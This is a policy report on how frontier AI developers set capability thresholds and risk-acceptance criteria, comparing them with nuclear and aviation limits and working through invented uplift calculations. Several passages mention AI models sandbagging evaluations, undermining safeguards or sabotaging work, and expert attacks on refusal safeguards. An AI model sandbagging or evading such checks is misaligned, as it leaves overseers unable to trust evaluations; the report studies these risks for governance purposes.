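# Acceptance criteria and safety-level thresholds for frontier AI models

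## What an acceptance criterion is and how it entered AI safety frameworks

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. Safety regulators have long used such rules, often written as numbers. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Engineers can check whether a design meets that limit.

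Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. The rules go by various names, including responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework, and this report calls them all "frameworks". Most contain a scale of dangerous abilities, with stronger precautions at each step. Few contain anything like the aviation figure. Whether such a scale can serve as an acceptance criterion depends on what its steps measure.

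### The vocabulary

Sixteen companies agreed on a definition of frontier AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model of 2023 may no longer be one today.

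In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as an event certain to kill ten people every year. AI safety frameworks deal almost entirely with rare, very severe harms. Anthropic (2023) limited the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets a similar minimum severity. Neither company gave a figure for the probability of such harm that it would tolerate.

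Developers write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a harm. In a simple example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group uses AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, then extorts small firms with ransomware. This differs from ordinary cybersecurity, where a threat model describes attacks on the system rather than, as here, mostly harm the system could help to cause. Each step can be assessed for uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of carrying out the harmful task. The usual comparison is between the chance of success with and without the model. To use invented figures, if a student with textbooks would succeed at a dangerous synthesis one time in a hundred, and three times in a hundred with a model, the uplift is two percentage points. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025),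 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that published frameworks typically share one core biological threshold, with slight variations. The threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

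A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. A safety level is a named step in a framework that links such a threshold to a specific set of safeguards.

### When to act, and when the action is enough

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Refusals did not count in the model's favour, because someone who stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore asked what the model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of the original training.

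Suppose that the microbiology model meets this description. Anthropic now has to secure the weights and build safeguards, but whether it may release the model depends on a separate test. World-class experts and prompt engineers attack the model in the form users would get, with its refusal training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. The model passes if the experts fail to extract information good enough to significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

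The threshold is used to decide when to act, and the acceptance criterion is used to decide when the action has been enough, so the same model can be above the threshold and still meet the criterion. Better safeguards change only what the experts manage to get out of the model. They never bring it back under the threshold, because its knowledge stays the same.

Anthropic's criterion was loose. The phrase "significantly enables" leaves a lot to judgement, and a failed attack is evidence only of what one team could do in the hours it had. It still counts as a criterion because the company wrote it down beforehand and a model could fail it.

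OpenAI used one scale for both jobs. Its 2023 framework grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI planned to grade each model twice, first without safeguards, in the most dangerous version it could produce, and then with them. It would use the first grade to guide its security and mitigation work. It could deploy a model only if the second grade was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. In the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "high" includes meaningfully helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, while "medium" means helping people who are already experts. OpenAI might therefore deploy a model graded high without safeguards if, with them, it meaningfully helped only experts. This is a rule about residual risk, though the grades describe the kind of help a model gives,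 not how likely anyone is to be hurt.

### Why the threshold stands in for the criterion

Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI developers most often express their acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, using capability as a proxy for risk. This substitution is easy to miss because *threshold* can mean either the point where a developer must do more or the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses both meanings within two paragraphs. It introduces thresholds as points above which additional mitigations are necessary, then describes company frameworks as containing thresholds at which risks would be unacceptable.

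The Seoul text has the same ambiguity, with more at stake. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to proceed only if they judged that residual risks would stay below those thresholds. They also agreed that a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities. The comparison then stops making sense, because residual risk can't be measured against a level of capability, such as skill in microbiology. A company that chooses capability thresholds still needs a rule for how much safeguarding is adequate, and the commitments leave that rule to the company.

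There are still decent reasons to use the proxy. A developer can test what a model knows before releasing it. The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many people want to cause one and what else they have available, and because the worst outcomes have little or no history to estimate from. The Seoul signatories wanted it to be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that providing affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible at the time, so a criterion that required such evidence would have effectively banned the models it covered.

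The proxy also works tolerably well as long as models stay below the threshold. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, nobody needs to work out how much safeguarding is enough. That was the situation when these documents first appeared. Anthropic placed Claude 2, and probably the rest of that year's frontier models, below ASL-3. The missing criterion starts to matter once a model crosses the threshold.

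Using capability as a proxy for risk leads to what Ziosi and colleagues describe as a loss of context. Capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are, and safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete harm. For example, two copies of the same model have the same capabilities but pose different risks if one is open only to vetted researchers and anyone can download the other. Anthropic recognized this in 2023, when it warned that its expert test might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass.

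### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt one, effective 19 September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined only its current level and the next one up, and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It also undertook to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

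OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the four-grade scale, which it applied to cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It described its estimates of where the upper grades lie as speculative. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. Its steps are called Critical Capability Levels, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists the domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

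Four days later, on the opening day of the Seoul summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which made the format part of a voluntary international pledge. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included Zhipu.ai of China. Companies without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep a risk below the threshold. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitment and added that it would "obviously" have to come with regulation.

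The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compares the three frameworks published by then, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 there were twelve. The 2025 edition lists no framework from six of the sixteen original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai), but includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the sixteen. METR looked for nine elements in each framework and counted how many frameworks had them.

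| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

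Only the Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA frameworks lack capability thresholds. The thresholds in the other frameworks mostly concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Amazon and xAI state conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, so either company could keep developing a dangerous model internally without triggering a rule to stop.

None of the nine elements is an acceptance criterion. The closest are the two halting conditions, which METR describes as commitments to stop if a dangerous capability emerges before the "appropriate mitigations" are in place. An acceptance criterion would have to define "appropriate". The table can't show how many of the twelve do so, because METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how precise it was.

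Explicit talk of acceptance came later than the thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI made acceptance criteria part of a regulatory text in July 2025, and that September Google DeepMind (2025) added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its account of how it assesses a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European code and a Californian law, separates the acceptance decision from the risk tiers, with a heading for each. OpenAI says it decides whether to accept a risk by reviewing the tiers, adding a safety margin and forming a holistic judgement, but it gives no figure for the residual risk it would accept.

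In 2025 developers began to apply the upper levels of these scales, which they had written for future systems, to real models. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards that May, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "high" for biological and chemical risk in July, and more models followed in 2026. A high label does not prove a high capability. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule this out. That is sensible caution, but it makes the label a poor measure of danger. It also leaves open whether a stricter threshold, adopted by a developer or a law, lowers the chance of harm or only changes the model's label. If Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold lower in 2023, more models would have come under ASL-3 safeguards, but this would have lowered the risk only if the safeguards worked and the company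 would not have used them anyway.

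## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A developer needs a limit on risk before it can judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Choosing that limit means deciding how much extra danger other people should have to live with so that the model can exist. Companies already make this choice by default, even if they never calculate the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its system's instructions.

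### Ways to write a limit

The most exact way to define acceptable risk is with a pair of numbers, one for severity and one for probability. Regulators often set several pairs and plot them as a line, whose slope reflects a moral view about large disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear industry accepts an accident with 10 deaths at a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and one with 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

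A developer can also name an outcome it will never accept, without giving a probability. One framework examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reserves its "critical" level for dangers such as spreading the ability to create a new biological threat that could kill millions, and the reviewers scored it 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. This approach spares the developer from estimating a probability it can't measure. But every model that knows some biology adds some chance of such an outcome, so a literal "never" would rule out all of them. In practice, somebody judges whether the chance is large enough to matter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for limits specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, and a phrase like "meaningful risk" is unlikely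 to meet that standard. It works better to describe a failure than a disaster, because a failure is easier to check for. Ziosi and colleagues cite the safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life, which an engineer can check by going through the parts one at a time.

Another method is comparison. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", European transport regulators require that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The regulator then only has to know which of two systems is riskier. This method works better for a railway that replaces another railway than for a technology without a predecessor, and it assumes that the existing risk is acceptable.

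Finally, a regulator can impose a duty to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This duty goes back to a British law of 1974 and is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators usually combine it with two risk thresholds. In UK nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, and ALARP applies in between. Critics call the duty vague and say it encourages excessive caution. Applying it also requires putting a price on safety. When advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a similar duty in 1980, they suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent one delayed death from cancer and $5 million to prevent one early death. An AI developer could easily price a new safeguard but has no good estimate of the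 deaths it would prevent, so the calculation would rest mostly on the cost, which would favor spending less.

### Numbers in nuclear power and aviation

Nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a commercial US reactor until a federal study supplied one in 1975. Before then, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's advisers drafted the first safety goals. The Commission began a trial of one version in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. Hossein Nourbakhsh tells this history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

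The policy compares nuclear risk with the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the same proportion applies to deaths from cancer. Nobody can observe risks that small, so the NRC also uses figures for events earlier in an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, which are easier to calculate and for a designer to influence.

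| Industry | What the figure limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
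| Several industries and countries | An accident that kills 1,000 people | From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year |

The lower-level figures can become inconsistent with the goal they serve. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the one-in-a-million limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. They proposed relying instead on the core-damage figure and a separate limit on how often the containment building may fail once the core is damaged. The advisers put that limit at one time in ten.

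The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body, derives aviation's figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours caused by all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the target equally among them, which gives a limit of one accident per billion flight-hours for each.

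Neither industry relies on numerical targets alone. The NRC ruled in 1990 that its quantitative objectives should not serve as licensing requirements because the calculations were still too uncertain, even though the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the health objectives required. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to help judge whether those regulations are good enough. The Federal Aviation Administration's non-binding circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that its probability can't be determined. Manufacturers have to include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability instead.

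In its 1983 trial policy, the NRC left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases", and promised to do everything necessary to keep those risks very low. This exception matters most for AI because many of the harms in AI frameworks involve someone who intends them, so they resemble the nuclear risks to which the NRC assigned no number.

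Reactor accidents are rare too, but engineers can estimate their rate by combining the rates of more ordinary events, such as a pump failing to start. Airlines also have accident statistics for the hours they fly. Frontier AI lacks that history, and Koessler and colleagues add that researchers understand poorly why the systems fail and that the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to attack. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, also argues that in mature fields the worst case is far smaller than human extinction and the system can't actively subvert its own assessment.

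### Using a limit to inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to write down risk limits. If a company sets a capability threshold without estimating how likely the harm is, the threshold may be too strict because few attackers could use the capability. Two thresholds may also permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. If the company stated the risk each threshold permits in expected deaths or dollar losses, it could see that it was, say, ten times more tolerant of cyberattacks than of biological attacks.

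A limit also commits the company before a model is finished. After that, people who want to release the model have every reason to find its risk acceptable, and the limit leaves them less room to do so. The company can still choose how to meet the limit, so a regulator wouldn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date. However, the company can pick convenient assumptions when it estimates the risk and present the result as a calculation. The paper suggests having different assessors estimate different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring an agent and releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the final number. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

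The authors conclude that a company should use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. To set them, the company writes a risk limit, models how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. The risk estimate can also directly inform a release decision, but only as one consideration. If it exceeds the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The authors would give risk limits a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

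This is close to what the NRC has done since 1990, but the NRC's goals are backed by regulations that a plant must obey regardless of its estimated risk. Most AI developers write their own thresholds. Under the paper's proposal, a company could learn that a threshold allows too much risk and keep that threshold anyway, because the capability is useful or because it distrusts the estimate. Sometimes that would be the right decision, but the company would be deciding about a danger that falls mostly on other people. The paper acknowledges this problem and argues that regulators should ideally set the limits.

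Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still list as unsolved the problem of defining acceptance criteria that are meaningfully tied to harms. They report that companies often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code requires to cover errors in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. They also doubt that cost-benefit analysis, one way to choose the limit itself, suits decisions with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to price. They warn that a single risk score can make an uncertain estimate look precise.

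### A worked example

In an invented example, a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. Two groups attempt such an attack each year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 2.1% chance with an unprotected version of it. The uplift is two percentage points per attempt, so the model adds about 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years.

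That is 400 times the limit. To meet it, the safeguards have to stop 99.75% of the uplift, which leaves each group with a 0.105% chance of success instead of 2.1%. This is a demanding target for refusals and misuse detection. Even under the generous assumptions that safeguards either fail completely or work completely on each attempt, and that attempts are independent, testers would need about 1,200 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that no more than 0.25% get through.

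The requirement also depends on how many groups try, which a developer can't find out by testing its model.

| Attempts per year | Attacks the unprotected model adds per year | Reduction needed | Share of uplift to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 40-fold | 97.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 400-fold | 99.75% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4,000-fold | 99.975% |

For the same model, a company that assumes one attempt every five years needs a hundredth of the protection of a company that assumes twenty a year. This supports Koessler and colleagues' caution, since a strict rule would reward companies for guessing low. A tenfold safety margin, which turns 400 into 4,000, covers only a tenfold error in the estimated number of groups.

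Even so, the calculation can settle some cases without knowing the true number of attackers. The model fails on every row of the table if the developer's safeguards reduce uplift only tenfold, and passes on every row if they reduce it 10,000-fold. A regulator could therefore make the limit binding when all reasonable assumptions give the same result and advisory when they don't. This is stricter than the paper's proposal but doesn't treat the estimates as precise.

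The choice of limit matters as much as the number of attackers. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission judged a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable and a 1 in a million chance acceptable. If "mass-casualty" means 1,000 deaths, and there are two attempts a year, the safeguards would have to reduce the uplift 40,000-fold to meet the stricter limit of 1 in a million.

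### The baseline problem

The example measures marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. So far, the baseline has been a world without AI help. Now suppose that another company has already published an open model, which anyone can download, and that it gives each group a 1.1% chance of success. The new model then adds only one percentage point, or 0.02 attacks a year, so the required reduction halves to 200-fold. The developer's task is easier because the open model has already raised the expected number of attacks elevenfold, from 0.002 a year to 0.022.

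There is a good argument for accepting this result. If the limit applied to total risk, the open model alone would have pushed the total to 220 times the limit, and the new developer could not comply even by deleting its own model. A limit that developers cannot meet gives them no reason to improve. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls the focus on marginal risk generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes the industry's case that frameworks are most useful where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

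Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, provided that the limit is an absolute amount. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Similarly, a relative limit of 5% would let a 0.1% chance of success rise to 0.105%, which matches the budget in the example. With a baseline of 1.1%, the same limit would allow a rise to 1.155%, which is eleven times as much added risk.

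Setting the limit as an absolute amount doesn't solve the problem if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose companies release twenty models, each of which raises a group's chance of success by the permitted 0.005 percentage points over the best help already available. Every release meets the limit, yet by the end each group's chance has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If the baseline were fixed at the chance of success before AI, the same limit would keep each group's chance at or below 0.105%, unless attackers gained something by combining models.

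Measuring a model's risk relative to competitors' models can remove the limit altogether. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and each gives a group a 2.1% chance of success. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other one. Each company therefore adds no risk relative to the other and satisfies any marginal limit, even though the two together add 0.04 attacks a year. GovAI found frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company could go further and count the models it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

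The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that judging models by their marginal risk undermines cooperation, since developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. It adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, one company's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputes the arithmetic with an example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. The commenter has a point. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. One company's marginal contribution is then 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. But this strengthens the post's conclusion, because marginal risk can look smallest when a catastrophe is almost certain.

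A developer can use marginal risk to judge whether holding back one model would prevent harm, given what everyone else has done, but not whether the resulting overall risk is acceptable. Developers could report marginal risk against both a fixed date before capable AI and the models available now. In the example, the required reductions are 400-fold and 200-fold respectively, and the gap between them shows how much the open model has changed the calculation. At present, readers often can't tell which baseline a developer has used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent in specifying the baseline.

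### Adding the risks together

Even a fixed baseline limits the risk from only one model and one kind of harm. If five developers each added a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of each of four different catastrophes, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 500 a year. Regulators in other fields address this by setting a limit on total risk first. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

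There is no agreed total of acceptable risk from AI to divide up. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly set criteria for accepting or rejecting each risk separately, and often don't cover the combined risk. A cyberattack measured in dollars, a pandemic measured in deaths and a violation of privacy are hard to put on one scale. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a developer may offset it with a larger reduction elsewhere, as some established risk-management methods allow. A company can answer these questions for its own models, but it can't decide how much of a shared total its competitors may use. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

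## Turning a risk limit into capability thresholds

A tester can't check a model directly against a limit such as one extra mass-casualty attack every 10,000 years, so developers work backwards from the harm to something they can look for in a model. They choose a harm, write a threat model of how someone could cause it, find the step at which people now fail, describe the ability that would get them past it, and pick a proxy measure for that ability. Google DeepMind follows roughly this order in setting its Critical Capability Levels. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

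### Choosing the harms

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has nearly the same list. It omits "measurable", but it counts an outcome as plausible only if Meta can simulate a path to it, which has a similar effect. Meta defines a "net new" outcome as one that nobody can currently achieve, at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.

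These criteria keep a framework short enough to use, but they can also leave out a danger because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Until it has better threat models and tests, it has put five other dangers into "research categories": long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards. A model that could sandbag or undermine safeguards might look safe in the categories OpenAI tracks.

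Developers also differ on whether to set thresholds for nuclear weapons. Google's weapons thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, whereas Anthropic now has them only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that fissile material is hard to get, so it can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

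Manipulation fits the criteria poorly because its effects may build up slowly. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, and OpenAI prefers to monitor it after release. Google has set what it calls an exploratory threshold for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.

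Specific harms are even harder to name for loss of control over an AI system. Meta instead defines the outcome as the failure of a control, such as the ability to monitor a system while it runs. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on where people use the model. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

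A minimum severity also excludes some cases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the minimum at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A hundred separate attacks that each killed ten people would not meet that minimum, although together they would kill 1,000.

### A biological threshold

Suppose a developer wants to prevent a small group without specialist training from carrying out a mass-casualty attack with a known biological agent. The threat model lists what the group would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model can help with particular bottlenecks, including acquiring materials and equipment, troubleshooting the design of a weapon, and releasing it.

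In the worked example above, a group had a 0.1% chance of success without a model. That could be the product of a 50% chance of acquiring the materials, a 1% chance of then producing a working weapon and a 20% chance of then releasing it effectively. Production is the main bottleneck, because perfect help with it could raise the group's overall chance a hundredfold, to 10%, while perfect help with acquisition could at most double it. If a model raises the chance of production from 1% to 21%, the overall chance becomes 2.1%, as in the example.

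The developer then describes the ability that would have this effect. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. To measure this, a developer might test whether the model can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure as well as an expert. It could also compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

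Ideally, the developer would calculate how much help from the model would exceed the risk limit. In the example, the limit allows a group's overall chance to rise only from 0.1% to 0.105%, so the chance of production may rise only from 1% to 1.05%. A trial with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting such a small rise would need more than 600,000 participants with the model and as many without it. A few dozen in each arm would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 21%. A strict limit may therefore imply a threshold far below anything a developer can measure.

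In practice, every biological threshold the Frontier Model Forum reviewed in 2025 describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to decide what the word means. The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough for an attacker to overcome physical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory. It recommends using these thresholds mainly to trigger further assessment or safeguards.

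### A cyber threshold

Meta publishes all five steps for one of its cyber threats. The harm is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from an attack through critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) in popular software. In the threat model, an AI system finds and exploits these flaws with much less money or time than anyone would need without frontier AI. The bottleneck is expert labor, because Meta is concerned with flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. The ability that removes this bottleneck is reliably finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in large, real-world programs.

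Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. It gets ten attempts at each challenge. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" without harder tests. If the rate is 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and tests the model on realistic attacks. The high rating stands if, for example, an agent produces working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software.

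The 75% figure is easier to reach than it looks. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need only about a 13% chance of success per attempt to reach 75% in ten. The same model would almost certainly succeed within a hundred attempts. Results from ten attempts are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who can easily make many more could do, though a simple challenge is also much easier than a defended network.

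The figure is a sensible filter because a model that often fails easy challenges is unlikely to manage hard attacks. But Meta doesn't derive it from a risk limit. It names an outcome to prevent but doesn't state what probability of it would be acceptable, so nobody can tell how much risk Meta accepts at a score of 74%.

Meta's example of a criterion for biological safeguards has the same weakness. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support weapons development, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical set. The safeguards in the worked example had to stop 99.75% of the uplift. One dangerous answer may be useless on its own, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and a refusal rate can't serve as a limit on risk without further argument.

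### The definitions now in force

OpenAI labels its capability thresholds High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the cyber definitions of these levels and OpenAI's reasons for them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still applied the Critical cyber threshold to its Astra model that September.

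Anthropic's thresholds come from the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Its two weapons thresholds are also called CB-1 (in *CB Threat Models*) and CB-2 (in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). Google added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 for significant risks that can arise below its Critical Capability Levels.

| Developer | Threshold | What reaches it | Type | Reason given |
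|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | Enables novices to create known threats | Uplift over 2021 tools | Could amplify existing paths to severe harm |
| OpenAI | Critical, biological and chemical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full production cycle without human help | Uplift or capability | Could create new paths to severe harm |
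| OpenAI | High, cyber | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Capability | Could upset the balance between attack and defense |
| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Capability | One actor could cause a catastrophe |
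| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Uplift | None beside the definition |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Capability, compared with 2023 AI | Scarce expertise is the main barrier |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Capability or outcome | Other threats could develop very quickly |
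| Google | Critical, weapons and cyber (one level each) | Gives attackers enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and outcome, compared with no generative AI | Minimum abilities needed for the main paths to harm |
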